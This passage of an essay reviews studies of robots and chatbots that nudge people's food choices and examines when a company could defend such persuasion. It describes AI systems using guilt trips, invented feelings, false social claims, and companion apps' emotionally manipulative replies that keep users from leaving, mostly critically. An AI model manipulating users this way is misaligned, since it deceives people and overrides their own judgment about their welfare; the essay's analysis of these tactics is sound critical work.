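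These figures make the default look stronger than it was. By chance, 65 percent of the default group had chosen apples on the first day, before the default applied to them. Their share rose by 20 points, which was not clearly more than chance, while the planning group's rose by 30 points, from 35 percent. People in the default group also expected to enjoy their second snack slightly less than the control group, and Lee and colleagues thought they might have felt pressured to eat healthily.

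The second experiment replaced the deliverer with Snackbot, a robot about 1.35 metres tall that carried a tray. It greeted each of 119 people, asked them a puzzle and told them to take a snack. For half of the visitors, apples and cookies were both on the tray. For the rest, the apples were on the tray and the cookies were in a bag hanging below it, in plain sight. The share of people taking an apple was 32 percent when both snacks were on the tray and 47 percent when the cookies were in the bag, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The robot didn't recommend either snack, so the nudge was only in how the food was arranged, as at a cafeteria counter.

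Although people could see the bag, hardly anyone seemed to notice its effect on them. Only 11 percent of those who had to reach into the bag for a cookie gave convenience as a reason for their choice, not significantly more than the 5 percent in the other group. Nobody raised concerns afterwards about where the cookies had been.

In the third experiment, 100 passers-by ordered a snack on a website. When all the snacks were on one page, 42 percent chose a healthy one. When the site displayed two snacks at a time and put the healthy ones first, everybody chose a healthy one. Adding an animated banner made little difference, with 95 percent choosing a healthy snack. The asymmetric strategy did not work. When the site put a large apple and a small one at the top, 47 percent chose a healthy snack.

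A result of 100 percent should worry defenders of nudges more than it pleases them. Lee and colleagues suggest that people went straight for the photographs without looking at the rest of the page. If so, some may never have known that unhealthy snacks such as brownies were still available within a click or two. In discussing ethics, they ask what happens when a design technically offers every choice but makes many of them easy to miss. A talking robot could create the same problem by listing three healthy snacks and letting the person assume the list is complete.

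The site's information page, which displayed calories and marked the healthy snacks with a green banner, did worst of all, with only 20 percent of people who saw it choosing a healthy snack. The difference from the ordinary page was marginal overall but clear among people who usually ate well. Of these people, 67 percent chose a healthy snack from the ordinary page and 20 percent from the one with calories. Lee and colleagues guess that the chocolate bars may have had fewer calories than people feared, or that looking at the healthy options may have satisfied the wish to be good.

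The groups had only about 20 people each, so this is weak evidence against honest labels. It also concerns a page full of numbers rather than a robot that recommends one snack and gives a reason. Still, an owner who hears that the oats have a good grade could feel entitled to the cake. A company that wanted to pass the publicity test would have to accept that risk, since it could not go back to the certificate.

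### Looking and pointing

Robots can also steer people without saying anything about food. Bickmore and colleagues' robot could turn its eyes to a particular snack, and several participants felt that its gaze and timing made the recommendation personal. One participant in the control group, whose robot never mentioned snacks, recalled that "it was looking at yogurt, so I thought, should I eat yogurt?" This is only one recollection, but it suggests that the robot had some influence on the control group's choices, which would make the 21.3 percent baseline less reliable.

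Terzioglu, Rebello and Bickmore (2023) studied silent gestures in *Influencing Health-Related Decision Making and Therapeutic Alliance with Robot Mobility and Deixis*. An anonymised manuscript of the work, *Influencing Health Decisions using Robot Counseling, Mobility, and Gesture*, gives the details. The researchers asked 23 people, 22 of whom finished, to pack 20 lunches for college students from a pantry of 45 foods, some of them fake. The orders for four lunches specified the contents. For eight of the other 16, a humanoid robot drove up to the pantry, looked at the participant and then at a healthy food, leaned forward and pointed at the food. If the participant didn't take it, the robot repeated the routine up to two more times.

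Participants took the food that the robot pointed at in 63 percent of these trials. The researchers compared this with 1 in 45, the chance of picking that food at random, but every lunch had to contain at least four items, so the chance of including it was higher. People also packed healthier lunches when the robot pointed than when it stayed in its corner, which is better evidence that pointing influenced their choices. The improvement was statistically significant on a standard index of diet quality.

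The people who complied most did not pack measurably healthier lunches than the others. The researchers suggest that participants may not have known exactly which food the robot was pointing at, but understood that it was meant to steer them towards something healthy. If so, the gesture worked more like wordless advice, or perhaps silent nagging, than like fruit placed at eye level, which is harder to recognise as a nudge and harder to ignore.

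Twelve of the participants had talked with the robot about nutrition beforehand, in a conversation meant to build trust. They trusted it more than the others did but complied slightly less often (60 percent against 66 percent, not a significant difference). The conversation may have had little effect on compliance because it was about the participants' own diets, and they were packing lunches for other people.

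People can see where a robot is looking without realising why. *Eating with an Artificial Commensal Companion* (Gallagher, Niewiadomski and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which ten students sat in front of two bowls of identical chocolates, supposedly to compare recipes. A toy robot kept glancing at the left-hand bowl. It made a happy sound when the student took a chocolate from that bowl, and an unhappy sound and a long, sad bow when they chose the other. People ate somewhat more from the left-hand bowl, but the difference was not significant, and the pandemic ended the study early. Of the six students whose survey answers were analysed, only one realised that the robot was trying to influence which bowl they chose. Half thought it was there purely to entertain them.

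A glance is easier to defend than a false warning because it makes no claim. A company could tell an owner who wants to eat more fruit that the robot looks at the fruit because people tend to look where others are looking. Most owners would probably find that harmless, and those who didn't could ask for the robot to look at them instead. The unhappy bow is harder to defend because it makes choosing the wrong bowl slightly awkward.

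A glance is also harder to question than a sentence because it contains no claim to check. The company would have to explain the glances in advance. Six students watched a robot do little but glance for three minutes, and they mostly failed to work out what the glances meant.

### Thirty-nine studies, mostly of one meeting

The refrigerator's techniques are not unusual, according to Xu and colleagues. Six studies used authority, three used social conformity, three used reciprocity and five used eye contact. Nine tried to strengthen the bond between person and robot, for example by having the robot call people by name. Scarcity was not among the 24 strategies Xu and colleagues identified. Nearly all the robots were encouraging, though one asked people who were exercising, "Can you even make it?"

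In their review, Xu and colleagues did not try to measure how well each of these techniques works, because the studies differed too much in the behaviour they targeted and how they measured it. More than half of the studies concerned physical activity, and only nine concerned food or drink.

In most studies, people also met the robot only once (14 of 18 in the laboratory and 11 of 20 in the field), so it is difficult to separate persuasion from the novelty of meeting a robot. A few studies lasted much longer, including one in a rehabilitation centre that ran for up to six months. The workplace snack robot that cited everyone on the floor was part of a three-week study. Only two studies took place in people's homes, and both were about exercise.

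Nine studies personalised what the robot said or did, for instance by using people's ages or past performance. Bickmore and colleagues have not yet done this, but they plan to adapt their robot's techniques, tone and persistence to each person. They also plan to remove the hidden operator and study how people interact with the robot over weeks or months.

A robot without an operator would probably compose many of its own sentences. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), people dividing up resources followed such a robot's suggestions in 22 of 36 attempts (61 percent), but the task did not involve food, and the figure has no baseline like the one in the refrigerator study. A company can check every line of a fixed script before an owner hears it, as somebody could have done with the certified nutrition robot. If the robot writes its own lines, the company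 can check only the robot's instructions beforehand and the record of what it said afterwards.

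## Persuasion tailored to one person

A company that writes a robot's script decides in advance what owners will hear. The company could instead give the robot a goal, such as getting its owner to eat fewer crisps, and let it learn by trial which messages work on that owner. Nobody at the company would then choose which message each owner hears. The robot would come to use "I will be sad if you take the crisps" in one kitchen because the person there tends to put the crisps back on hearing it, and it might use a different line next door.

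### From a record to a message

Suppose that an owner called Ana has asked such a robot for help eating fewer crisps.

The robot starts by recording the time of each exchange at the refrigerator, what it said, the tone it used, and what Ana took. With a camera and a microphone, it could also record how long she hesitated and how tired she sounded. Wearable sensors could provide more data. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot the heart rate and pupil size of the people it was arguing with, at first without telling those people.

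The robot uses this record to infer things Ana has never told it, such as that she prefers grapes to apples or that she gives in when someone sounds hurt. These inferences can be wrong. Wei and colleagues treat heart rate and pupil size as ambiguous clues to emotion rather than measurements of it, and a fast pulse may only mean that someone has just climbed the stairs.

Next, the robot chooses what to say. In the simplest version, it picks the message with the highest predicted compliance for this person at this moment:

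$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} P(\text{Ana complies} \mid m, x)$$

Here $M$ is the set of messages the robot could use, and $x$ is everything it has recorded and inferred about Ana, including the time of day. $P$ is the predicted chance that she takes the recommended snack after hearing message $m$, and $m^*$ is the message with the highest predicted chance. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the message is true or whether Ana would object to it.

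The set $M$ should include saying nothing. Behavioral Scientist's *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal* notes that the best option is sometimes no nudge at all. But this formula selects silence only when silence gets the most compliance.

Finally, the robot compares Ana's response with its prediction and adjusts the prediction for next time. It also has to try other lines now and then, because it would never discover a better one if it always used its best line so far, and this makes its persuasion an experiment on Ana alone with no end date.

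Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a working version of the choosing step for political arguments. They trained one model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. Another model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the person saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open-source models, this method shifted opinions 2.32 percentage points further than the same models did without it. It also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, although the researchers had not selected replies for inaccuracy.

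### Hypernudges

The legal scholar Yeung (2016) named this kind of influence in *‘Hypernudge’* and compared it with older kinds. A speed hump slows every vehicle that crosses it, including ambulances. Google Maps gives each driver separate directions and works out a new route if the driver ignores one. Neither forces anyone to do anything, but a hypernudge like Google Maps adapts to what the person does and to trends among other users. It also sends data back to its designers, who may reuse it for something else.

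Yeung considers hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, partly because one company can apply them to millions of people at once. She doubts that privacy notices make them legitimate, and cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that people who agree to share their data have not thereby agreed to let a company use it to deceive them.

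In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, the economist Mills (2022) replies that personalisation alone doesn't make a hypernudge. His example is text messages that reminded American students to apply for federal aid. Students who hadn't started received a message to begin, and those who had finished received one about any extra documents they needed. Tailoring the messages took a short computer script and no big data. Mills reserves "hypernudge" for a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback, and suggests that such systems may burden people by being hard to avoid, hard to understand and experimental.

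Mills's distinction matters a lot for the publicity test. The people who sent the reminders could have printed all of them on one page, with the rule for who got which, and defended each. If Ana's robot composes its own lines, nobody could list them in advance, because what it says tomorrow depends on how she responds tonight.

It also matters whether the robot tailors the choice it nudges Ana towards or the way it nudges her. An earlier paper, *Personalized nudging* (Mills, 2020), draws this distinction and calls the second kind delivery personalisation. If the robot recommends grapes because Ana prefers them, it personalises the choice. It uses her record to serve her tastes, and avoids the usual problem of nudges that suit most people but fit the rest badly. If it sounds hurt because she tends to give in when it does, it personalises the delivery, and uses the same record to get past her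 resistance. Some tailored delivery is harmless, such as raising the subject at breakfast because she said she prefers it, but the hardest cases for the publicity test all involve delivery.

### Defending the goal, the rule and the message

The philosopher Calboli points out in *Personalized transparency in digital nudging* that when a canteen puts the salad at eye level, it does so for every visitor. People who disagree about the placement are at least arguing about the same arrangement. But two owners of a snack robot who compared notes would have heard different remarks from it, and neither could tell whose were typical. The company might have all the logs, but there would be too many for anyone to read, and publishing them would reveal what its customers eat at night.

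Calboli argues that if policymakers want to promote public scrutiny of a nudge, they must say exactly what they changed and what justifies it. A sign announcing that the manager has rearranged the canteen to encourage healthy eating isn't enough, because diners might not realise that the salad's position was the nudge. They couldn't judge whether moving the salad was useful, and it might not be if, for example, the French fries were so cheap that nobody cared where the salad was.

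The publicity test begins with a company stating its method of influence. A company that sells a learning robot may be unable to do this in advance, because the robot may learn its method after it is sold. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) warns that a system can come to use nudges that nobody can clearly trace back to its original design.

The company could still offer a defence, but it would have to choose what to defend, and its goal is the easiest choice. "We help people eat well" would satisfy almost anyone, but it would equally justify a refrigerator that locks itself. Yeung makes a similar point about Facebook. She imagines a notice saying that an algorithm arranges the news feed to foster Facebook's commercial success, and finds it too vague to authorise steering people's votes. A notice that the feed favours Facebook's preferred candidates might do better,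 though only for users who read it.

The company could instead defend the selection rule, which is "The robot says whatever is most likely to make you take the fruit." A marketing phrase such as "The robot learns what works for you" would describe the same rule but hide what is wrong with it. On Klenk's account of manipulation, the rule is objectionable even when the robot gives a good reason, because the robot would have used a guilt trip if guilt had been more likely to work.

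The single message is the hardest to defend. The company would have to be able to tell Ana, "The robot said it would be sad because you give in when it says that after ten o'clock." Ana could accept the robot's goal, and generally like products that learn, without accepting this tactic.

The publicity test asks whether a company could defend each remark its robot makes, without requiring anyone to review them all. A manufacturer could fairly point out that no business defends every sentence its staff say to customers. Shops instead train their salespeople, set rules and deal with complaints. But a customer can ask a salesperson why they said something, and the salesperson can be ashamed of the answer. With a robot, only the people who set the rule can answer for a remark. They can do so without reading every log if the rule excludes messages they couldn't explain to the person who hears them.

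### What the restriction costs

A restriction of this kind will sometimes make the robot less effective. The figures below are invented to show how.

| What the robot does | Predicted chance that Ana takes the grapes | Could the company explain it to her? |
|---|---|---|
| Says "I will be sad if you take the crisps" | 60% | No. It made up the feeling, and the robot uses the line because she gives in to guilt. |
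| Says that all her neighbours chose fruit tonight, which is false | 50% | No |
| Says "You asked me to help you eat fewer crisps, and there are grapes" | 45% | Yes |
| Says nothing | 30% | Yes |

Without a restriction, the robot picks the guilt trip, and Ana takes the grapes on 60 of 100 evenings. If it may use only messages that the company could explain to her, it gives the true reason, and she takes them on 45. She would take them on 30 if the robot said nothing, so the restriction halves the robot's effect.

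This is a real loss if Ana wants to eat fewer crisps, and defenders of the restriction should admit it. But compliance is only a rough measure of what is good for her. On some of the 15 lost evenings, she may have thought about it and wanted crisps, perhaps because a friend was visiting, and guilt would have made her go without. The formula counts those evenings as successes. If she is the judge of her own welfare, only she can say how many of the 15 would really have been successes.

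The restriction only stops the company from using guilt without asking her, so she still has a way to get the 15 points back. The company could describe the guilt trip during setup, and she could choose to keep it. If she chose or wrote the lines herself, she would be doing what *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect* (Reijula and Hertwig, 2020) calls self-nudging, in which people design the settings for their own choices.

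The restriction reduces compliance for some owners but not others. Suppose that Ben finds a sad refrigerator ridiculous, so he complies 35 percent of the time when the robot uses guilt and 50 percent when it gives a true reason. The unrestricted robot would already give Ben the true reason, so the restriction doesn't change his compliance. It reduces compliance only among people on whom the indefensible messages work best, who are also the people who most need protection from them.

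The robot would also take a long time to learn these numbers from Ana alone. To have an 80 percent chance of telling 60 percent from 45 percent by the usual statistical standard, it would need to try each line about 170 times, which would take most of a year at one visit an evening. A robot can act on weaker evidence than a scientist would accept, but a company in a hurry would combine the records of many owners. Ana might then hear the guilt trip because it worked on other people who open the refrigerator late, and an honest explanation would have to include that too.

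### A robot that also tailors its explanations

A robot that can tailor its messages can also adjust how much it reveals about them to each person. In *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?*, Calboli asks whether it should. One owner might want the robot to explain every nudge, while another might prefer to notice the nudges without help. Calboli suspects that constant explanations could annoy people and spoil their relationship with the robot.

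Calboli's hardest case is a woman with obesity who relies on a robot to lose weight and perhaps save her life. She believes, rightly or wrongly, that any transparency would keep her from her goal, so she asks the robot to hide its nudges completely and irrevocably. Calboli compares her request to John Stuart Mill's example of people who sell themselves into slavery, which Mill thought nobody should be free to do. Calboli does not settle whether the robot should grant her request.

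Her wish not to be told about the nudges is compatible with the publicity test. The company must be able and willing to defend its methods to her, but she doesn't have to listen. The company should worry about her wish to make the arrangement irrevocable. If she later develops an eating disorder, or the company starts promoting a sponsor's snacks, she will have given up her means of finding out how the robot is influencing her. The robot could give her most of what she wants by staying quiet about its methods while keeping a log that she, or a doctor she names, can open at any time. Her request for silence still wouldn't permit the company to use messages it couldn't defend.

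Calboli also considers a robot that learns which mix of nudging and explanation is most effective, for example by timing both to the owner's daily rhythms. He worries that people who feel watched will push back to recover their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. If the robot judges its explanations by compliance, it may also learn to explain itself when the owner is least likely to take anything in. In his paper on digital nudges, Calboli judges a nudge's effectiveness by whether it changes behaviour, and a safeguard's by whether people actually deliberate and scrutinise. A robot that picks its explanations with the same formula as its messages therefore turns those explanations, which were meant as a safeguard, into nudges.

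### How much tailoring adds

Yeung's worry about power assumes that tailoring works well, but experimental results are mixed. In the largest experiment, which found only a small effect, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to AI models about 707 political issues. They tailored some of the conversations by telling the model what the person thought and why, by training models on conversations that included such details along with age, gender and politics, or by using the same information to select the most persuasive reply. On average, tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive.

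A well-known study by Salvi and colleagues (2025) seems to contradict this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that the study had 900 participants, and that GPT-4 with personal information about them had 81.2 percent higher odds of persuading them than a human without it. That increase would raise a 50 percent chance to about 64 percent. But both the persuader and the information differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with AI, so theirs is the better estimate of what tailoring adds.

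Results on donations also conflict. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Falsely personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both studies. A robot that tailors its appeals to a wrong guess about its owner could therefore be less persuasive than one that uses generic appeals.

The most striking result in favour of tailoring comes from a very small experiment, in which Wei and colleagues had 24 people each hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it received their heart rate and pupil size. Across all four conversations, people moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. However, when the chatbot had the sensor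 data, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, which it did not receive otherwise. It asked fewer questions and made more flat statements in those conversations, which may have been what people found persuasive. Even after the researchers revealed the sensing, one participant "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it", so telling Ana about a sensor would not necessarily help her recognise its effect on a particular remark.

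Choosing the best message for someone requires predicting how they will respond, and current models do this only moderately well. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected 1,035 conversations in which people asked an AI, often one with a hidden incentive, for everyday advice. Four models, including the one that had given the advice, then read the conversations and predicted how far each person's belief had moved. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores clearly improved the predictions of only one model. Existing tools for detecting manipulative language were almost useless for predicting how far beliefs moved, so a company couldn't rely on them to find the robot's most influential lines.

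The evidence on food is less direct. The diet robot that Raggioli and colleagues tested tailored its suggestions for everyone, so there was no untailored version to compare. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) reports two experiments with 529 people, one on instant coffee and one on hotels. Every option already matched the person's stated preferences, and only the explanation varied. Choices were essentially unchanged when the explanation plainly stated how sustainable an option was. When it framed the same information more persuasively, 69 percent of people picked a sustainable option, and when it mentioned what other people choose, 67 percent did. A robot restricted to true reasons could therefore still become more persuasive through how it words them, if the company were willing to explain the wording.

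None of these experiments tested a robot that spends months learning how one person responds to the same choice. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) note in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that most studies of AI persuasion use generic messages, and they call for research that follows people over time. A log of Ana's last 200 snacks might predict her next one much better than her age and politics predict her view of a tax. The small effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found is a reason to doubt the more alarming claims about tailoring, but a home robot might still do better.

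Their results also suggest that an honest robot may lose less than 15 points. The most persuasive of the eight strategies they tested relied on facts and evidence. When they told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The arguments were about politics, though, and a false warning about the last yogurt may work differently on someone who is hungry. A company would also have to check the facts its robot used, because only 62 percent of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to rely on information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

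## Persuasion that works through a relationship

Most of the tailoring experiments lasted one conversation, so participants had no history with the machine. Ana would hear her robot every evening, and if she grew fond of it, "Have the grapes" could sway her even if the robot had learned nothing about which words work on her. This kind of persuasion works because a person likes the speaker, trusts them or feels answerable to them.

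### How a program becomes likeable

Timothy Bickmore studied persuasion through relationships long before his work on a robot in a refrigerator. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore and Picard (2005) defined a relational agent as a machine or program designed to build a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user. Their agent, Laura, was an animated exercise adviser that talked with people on their home computers for about ten minutes a day. People answered by picking phrases from a menu.

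Laura used methods that people use on each other. The program made small talk, greeted users by their first names, joked, and said it was sorry when someone reported feeling unwell. It also stored what users told it, so if one mentioned that she liked exercising with a friend, Laura could ask about the friend later.

To find out what the friendliness added, Bickmore and Picard randomly assigned 101 people to a friendly Laura, a businesslike Laura or no Laura. After a month, people rated their liking for the friendly version at 5.21 out of 7 and for the businesslike one at 4.61. For their last goodbye, they could choose between "Bye" and a line telling Laura they would miss her. In the friendly group, 69 percent said they would miss her, compared with 35 percent in the businesslike group. Three people, all from the friendly group, pleaded with the researchers to leave the program running.

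Bickmore and Picard also measured the working alliance, a psychotherapy term for the bond between a client and a helper (liking and trust) and their agreement on tasks and goals. The friendly version strengthened the bond but not the agreement, and its users did not exercise more than those who had the businesslike version. The researchers suggest that a bond may not be enough by itself, or that they had too few participants to detect an effect. Many users found the conversations repetitive by the end, and a few said this had reduced their motivation.

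People came to like the refrigerator robot faster. After one session, participants in Bickmore and colleagues' study rated their liking for it at 6.19 out of 7 and their trust in it at 5.52. They placed the relationship a little nearer to "close friend" than to "complete stranger". Rapport was about as high among people who had heard only chat about refrigerators, so the robot didn't need to give useful advice to be liked.

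### From liking to compliance

People who like a speaker can come to trust them and do what they suggest. Bickmore and Picard cite the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a standard theory of persuasion. According to this model, people rely on how likeable and trustworthy a speaker is when a decision matters little to them, and hardly at all when it matters a lot. Choosing a snack is usually a minor decision, so someone may accept a robot's suggestion about it even if they would question the robot's advice about surgery.

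One result from the refrigerator study is at most weak evidence for this theory. People who cared less about a healthy diet took the recommended snack more often (a correlation of −0.48). But the reported significance level matches a sample of 21, which suggests that the calculation included the eight people who never heard a recommendation.

People may also comply because they want to please. Several of Bickmore and colleagues' participants enjoyed having the robot approve of their choice, and one said it was good to know "that your decisions are validated". The same wish can make people feel guilty, and some participants did, especially after several unhealthy snacks in a row. Others said the robot's calm tone kept them from feeling bad.

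Feeling watched can influence people even if they feel no affection for the robot. Some participants said they switched to a healthier snack because the robot had noticed them. Others were uneasy because they didn't know what it could see or remember.

Yet people in a different study valued a robot because it didn't judge them. Nicole Robinson, who led a trial of a robot health coach, told Monash Lens that people found it easier to be open with it about embarrassing habits such as drinking a lot of soda. The two findings are compatible because being with a robot probably feels less judgmental than being with a clinician but more judgmental than being alone, and people usually choose snacks at home alone.

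### A robot that helped people snack less

Robinson's trial is the best evidence here that a robot can change snacking over several weeks. In *Social robots as treatment agents* (2020), her team randomly assigned 26 adults to start a robot-delivered programme at once or after a four-week wait. The robot taught functional imagery training, which Andrade, Khalil and colleagues had tested with human trainers in *Functional Imagery Training to reduce snacking* (2016). In this method, people picture in detail how good it would feel to snack less, recall past successes, and practise these images during a routine act such as washing their hands.

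In a pilot reported in *A social robot to deliver a psychotherapeutic treatment*, Robinson and Kavanagh (2021) randomly assigned 26 people to start a robot-delivered programme to reduce snacking either immediately or after a wait. After four weeks, those who had started immediately were snacking much less, while those still waiting had hardly changed. Snack episodes fell by 55 percent with the robot, compared with 49 percent when a trained clinician delivered a similar programme. The comparison with the clinician is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to one or the other, and in such a small pilot a six-point difference is no evidence that the robot was better. Twenty people completed the treatment, and the 18 people interviewed spoke well of the robot's sociable manner, but those who dropped out may have liked it less.

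People who reported a stronger working alliance with the robot also cut their snacking more. The bond may have caused the reduction, but there are other explanations. Someone who has just halved their snacking has good reason to think well of the robot that helped. A third factor may also produce both. In *Deploying a robotic positive psychology coach to improve college students' psychological well-being*, more agreeable students reported a stronger alliance with a robot coach (3.68 against 3.01 on average), and agreeable people might also be more inclined to follow a programme. The imagery itself may matter more than who teaches it. Andrade and colleagues gave 45 people one session of about 40 minutes and a short phone call, and snacking fell after that too, though there had been little time for a relationship to form.

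To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the relationship deliberately and see whether behaviour changes too. With Laura, the bond grew stronger but exercise did not increase. In *Human cues in eHealth to promote lifestyle change* (2024), Cohen Rodrigues, de Buisonjé and colleagues gave 121 young adults a text-based walking coach for three weeks and added small talk, humour and empathy for some of them. People with a stronger alliance answered the coach on more days. But the friendly content did not strengthen the alliance, so the experiment could not show that a stronger alliance causes people to stick with a programme.

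Two other results are more favourable to robots. It is plausible that fondness for a robot makes people follow its advice, but neither study establishes this. In *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT*, people who received therapy exercises from a robot reported doing more of them between sessions (an average score of 3.85) than people who used an on-screen avatar (2.23) or plain text (1.62). Each group had only about 13 people, and a robot differs from a page of text in many ways besides being likeable. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes a study of 61 women. Those who talked with a relational agent about stress and health later ate more fruit than those who spent an hour going through leaflets with a technician, but the study had no unfriendly version of the agent for comparison.

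### Companion chatbots that ask people to stay

A robot that gains influence through a relationship can use it when someone says no. Companion chatbots provide the clearest evidence, because their users turn down further conversation every time they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of six popular companion apps in which a language model posed as a user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, the researchers classed 37 percent of the replies as emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. They found no manipulative replies on the sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish, so a chatbot can offer company without these tactics.

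The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes with an AI companion named Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Another 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to "goodbye" | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
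| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 70 |

The plea in the last row is closest to "I will be sad if you take the crisps". Of the five replies, it kept people for the shortest time, though still more than twice as long as a neutral farewell. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed after any of the replies. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" line, and anger led people to write back after the other replies. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to play little part, since it usually arises between people who are already close.

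People also kept talking out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had sent at least one more message after saying goodbye. The person replied politely in 43 percent of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75 percent. One participant answered repeated pleas by reassuring the chatbot that it had been more than enough. These people knew they were talking to an AI, and they had been talking to it for 15 minutes. However, the researchers had told them when to say goodbye, so some of them may not have minded staying.

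In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" line worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. Influencing someone at the point of refusal therefore doesn't require much of a relationship. But that line relies on curiosity, and 15 minutes is much shorter than a year, so the experiment doesn't show whether long attachment would make a guilt trip more effective.

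The ratings in the last column suggest that customers don't always punish manipulation. People disliked the plea and the grabbed arm, but they were no keener to quit after the "one more thing" line than after a neutral farewell, even though they recognised it as more manipulative. A snack robot could copy the trick by saying "Before you take those, there's something I want to tell you." If there is nothing to tell, the company would have to admit that the robot pretends to have news to make its owner hesitate over the crisps. Few owners would accept that, though perhaps not many would complain.

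### A friend who says "skip the crisps"

Friends also use affection to persuade. If Ana's friend Marta says "skip the crisps" and Ana does, mostly because she likes Marta, hardly anyone would object. Letting affection influence what someone eats therefore can't be wrong in itself, so critics of the robot need to identify a relevant difference between the robot and a friend.

Unlike the robot, Marta cares about Ana. Her concern gives Ana some reason to trust the advice, because Marta would drop the subject if she noticed that Ana had stopped eating properly. It also means that Marta is pleased when Ana takes the advice. Ana can trust a robot without such concern if its advice is reliable, just as people trust smoke alarms. But if she puts the crisps back to please the robot, she gives them up for no one's sake, because nobody is pleased.

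One of Laura's users told Bickmore and Picard that they didn't know whether Laura cared or had feelings, but "it worked for me and I'm happy." That is a good defence of a program that helps people do what they want and whose warmth they can accept or ignore, but it doesn't cover an owner who gives in because she feels sorry for the machine.

Friends also influence each other. Ana can tell Marta to stop smoking, and Marta knows that if she nags too much she may lose a friend. Ana influences the robot too, in a loose sense, because it learns from her responses. But she changes only what it says, while the company sets its goal. Many acceptable relationships are just as one-sided. A therapist learns far more about a patient than the patient learns about the therapist, and professional rules provide the restraint that friendship otherwise would. The robot would need similar rules, such as making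 only one suggestion per visit and never repeating it after a refusal.

Somebody also designed the attachment. Marta may work at being liked too, perhaps by keeping a list of birthdays. Bickmore and Picard ask whether it is bad to do such things deliberately when one stands to gain from them, but they don't give a firm answer. Therapists deliberately build an alliance with patients because patients do better with one, so being deliberate can't be wrong in itself. The purpose of the warmth matters more. Marta would still be kind if Ana ignored all her advice about food, whereas a company that tests different kinds of small talk and keeps whichever sells the most fruit would drop the kindness as soon as it stopped increasing sales.

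This difference matters most for the publicity test because it concerns a motive that Ana can't observe. A company could easily enough explain the design to an owner who had asked for help with snacks, much as a therapist could explain the alliance to a patient. The design would be harder to explain to someone who bought the robot for companionship and never asked for advice about food.

The last difference is the freedom to walk away. Leaving the robot seems easier than leaving Marta, because Ana can switch it off without an awkward conversation and they have no friends in common, but people who are attached still find it hard. De Freitas and colleagues mention that users of the companion app Replika reacted with something like grief when the company removed its erotic roleplay. The example also shows that a company can change the relationship overnight without asking the user.

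Ana should not have to give up the robot altogether to avoid its advice. She can tell Marta to stop mentioning crisps and still have her round to dinner. If she can silence the robot's advice only by giving up the evening chat as well, she loses some company by refusing the advice. Separate switches for the advice and the chat would solve this cheaply, and a manufacturer that refused to provide them would have to explain why.

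### "I was built to be liked"

Suppose the robot tells Ana this during setup and she still likes the robot afterward. It isn't clear whether the disclosure has helped her.

There are reasons to think it hasn't. Liking is not a false belief, so learning the truth need not end it. Laura's users knew she was a computer character. Bickmore and Picard added "at least in the best way she can" to a statement about Laura understanding the user, so that people could answer it honestly. Most of the friendly group still chose to tell Laura they would miss her. The admission may even make the robot more likable, because a speaker who volunteers an awkward fact about itself seems honest. And Ana gives her snacks so little thought that a sentence she heard in March is unlikely to come to mind at ten o'clock on a June night.

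On the other hand, Ana can stay fond of the robot while giving that feeling less weight in her decisions, just as people enjoy a salesperson's company and still compare prices. Her fondness is also better founded if it survives learning how the robot works than if it depends on not knowing. Readers can love a character in a novel while knowing the character is invented. If she knows how the robot works, she could also choose a plainer voice for it or check its advice with a dietitian. Bickmore and Picard call educating users an important step towards preventing manipulation by relational agents.

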